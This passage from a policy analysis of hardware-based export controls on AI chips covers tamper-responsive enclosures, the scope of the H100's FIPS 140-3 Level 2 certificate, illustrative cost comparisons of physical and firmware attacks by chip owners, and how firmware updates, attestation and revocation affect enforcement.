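If the owner has opened 1 percent of a large stock of chips and the inspector examines 300, the chance of finding at least one opened chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent. This assumes that opening a chip always leaves visible damage and that the owner cannot influence the sample. A smuggled chip in an undeclared building cannot be in the sample, so the inspector would not see a torn seal on it.

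Tamper response matters more for chips that no inspector will see. Scher and Thiergart describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a design in which a secure processor beside an AI chip can restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

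With an enclosure like this, the owner would lose a chip with every failed attack. An honest owner could also lose one if a rough delivery or a coolant leak triggered the sensors. The sensors need electricity even when the chip is in a box, because otherwise an attacker could tamper with the chip while the power was off. O'Gara and colleagues therefore include a secure power source among the components that on-chip enforcement may need.

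Tamper detection would not help much with the resistance check in today's charging plugs, because the plug has no key to erase and an attacker could imitate it without opening it.

### What the H100's certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is an American government standard for products that use cryptography to protect sensitive data, and the programme that tests products against it is a joint effort with Canada. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process, reports that the H100 passed at Level 2 and received certificate 5446. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to the standard for users of one of AMD's own chips, explains what each level requires physically:

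| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the device's internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, and a response to tampering at removable covers and doors that immediately erases unprotected keys |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately caused faults |

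Level 3 also requires either built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions or rigorous testing under them, and Level 4 makes the built-in protection compulsory.

At Level 2, opening the device has to leave signs, but the device does not have to detect the attempt or erase its key. Those signs help a company that wants to know whether a stranger has interfered with its equipment, but they do little to stop a hostile owner who never shows the chip to anyone. An attacker may also learn about a key without opening the device, for instance by measuring how much power the device uses. The standard's test metrics for such attacks apply only at Levels 3 and 4, according to atsec (2019), a company that tests security products.

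An enforcement scheme that assumes the owner may cheat needs evidence that the chip can withstand attacks by its owner, and the H100's Level 2 certificate doesn't provide it. The certificate doesn't show that anyone can extract the chip's key, either. A product's overall level is the lowest it achieved in any area tested, so parts of the H100 may meet a higher standard. Nvidia's defences against deliberately induced faults, for example, go beyond the physical requirements of Level 2.

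Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* reports that a line of hardware security modules, devices built to store keys, passed at a higher level, Level 3, in July 2026. An AI chip is harder to enclose this way because it may give off several hundred watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. A separate security processor, as in FlexHEG, might be easier to protect, but the enclosure would still have to stop the owner from disconnecting the processor from the AI chip.

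Testing is also slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of the official list of products under test, dates the H100's entry 22 February 2024. The Thales modules hold certificate 5450, according to Thales TCT, and they passed by 29 July 2026. If certificates are numbered in order, the H100 probably received certificate 5446 around then or earlier. Its validation may therefore have taken more than two years, and the chip had already been on sale since late 2022.

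A security module for Nvidia's newer Vera products entered the final stages of FIPS 140 certification on 21 August 2026 and was still under review in early November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. If Congress required a certificate for export, new chips could wait a long time for approval unless testing became faster.

### Cost per chip

An attack that is expensive to carry out on each chip is a much smaller threat than one that, once found, can be repeated cheaply on every chip. Petrie considers it most important to protect against the second kind.

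The following figures are invented to illustrate the difference, apart from the chip's price. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 each, so suppose that a chip costs $40,000. A physical attack needs a laboratory costing $1 million and $20,000 of work on each chip. A flaw in the firmware costs $20 million to find, after which using it costs $100 per chip. For N chips, the totals are

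physical attack: $1,000,000 + $20,000 × N

firmware flaw: $20,000,000 + $100 × N.

| Number of chips | Physical attack, cost per chip | Firmware flaw, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30,000 (75% of the chip's price) | $200,100 (500%) |
| 1,000 | $21,000 (53%) | $20,100 (50%) |
| 10,000 | $20,100 (50%) | $2,100 (5%) |
| 100,000 | $20,010 (50%) | $300 (less than 1%) |

Using the firmware flaw becomes cheaper than the physical attack at about 950 chips. O'Gara and colleagues say that developers typically train the most advanced AI systems on more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. At that scale, the physical attack would add $2 billion to a $4 billion purchase, while using the flaw would add $30 million.

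Even the physical attack may not stop smuggling. If a buyer in a forbidden country will pay $70,000 for a $40,000 chip, a smuggler who spends $20,000 on the attack still makes $10,000, before transport and other costs. The attack has to be unreliable or slow as well as expensive. Suppose that it destroys one chip in five. Each working chip then costs

($40,000 + $20,000) / 0.8 = $75,000,

and the smuggler loses money. Time also limits a state that can ignore the expense. If one technician needs a day for each chip, 50 technicians would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to treat 100,000 chips. By then the chips would be badly out of date.

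These figures depend on each chip having its own key and on the verifier knowing which chip should answer from which site. If the verifier accepted a signature from any genuine chip, the owner could attack one chip and use its key to answer for thousands.

The charging attacks use cheap equipment, and the knowledge behind them applies almost everywhere because the same weakness appeared in seven standards. Their main limit is that someone has to visit every plug. A chip owner with a usable firmware flaw doesn't face that limit, because the chips are all in one building and the owner can install software on thousands of them at once.

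### Repair after deployment

Any fix to the charging signals has to work with millions of older cars and chargers. Even the circuit that Shi and colleagues propose therefore falls back on the old, forgeable check when the car or the plug lacks the new parts.

A chip maker can repair firmware more quickly. Petrie estimates that a firmware licensing system would take about three months to reach a first working version and six months to become more robust, compared with two to four years for one built into new hardware. Nvidia regularly updates installed products. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists fixes released on 28 July 2026 for networking equipment and a program that exports monitoring data from GPUs.

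Updates can also activate functions that a chip already contains. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the H100 reached the market in late 2022 with hardware for confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. Customers could not use this feature until Nvidia released the supporting software in July 2023. An update could not have added this protection to a chip that lacked the circuits for it.

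A verifier can refuse old firmware on a chip, which may be the greatest advantage chips have over charging connectors. A charger that rejected every old car would leave drivers stranded. A chip can report its firmware version in a signed attestation, and Petrie recommends also checking that the chip has permanently blocked earlier versions. If a chip failed this test, a regulator could send an inspector or ask the owner to update it, and the chip could keep working in the meantime. But a smuggler can avoid the test by running the chip offline.

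Chips also have compatibility problems. Some Hopper GPUs can work around a failing part of their memory, which changes the measurements the chip signs. NVIDIA warns that older drivers do not recognise the change, so a genuine chip can fail attestation after a legitimate repair. A newer driver fixes the problem. A regulator who treated every mismatch as tampering would wrongly accuse owners who were just running an old driver.

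Updates also complicate certification. A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to particular versions of a product, so an owner who installs a security fix may be running firmware the certificate does not cover. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance from September 2025 on reusing evidence from physical tests. Reuse makes sense when an update changes the firmware but not the casing.

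Updates cannot fix every flaw, because Nvidia cannot rewrite the device key in a chip's fuses or the permanent code that runs first. Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate if a thief copies its key. But if a design error exposed the keys of a whole generation, revoking all of those chips' certificates would make honest owners' chips fail the check too, and regulators would have to rely on inspections until owners replaced the chips.

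Nvidia opposes kill switches partly because of this permanence. It regards a switch wired into the chip as a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. That is a good reason to keep complicated enforcement rules in firmware, where the maker can correct them. It is a weaker objection to a location check that uses a key already in the chip, because the check adds no new circuit that could be permanently flawed.

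Flaws in silicon disappear as owners replace their chips. Data centres often replace AI chips within several years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, while many cars stay on the road for well over a decade. Smuggled chips may stay in use longer than most, since their owners can't easily buy newer ones.
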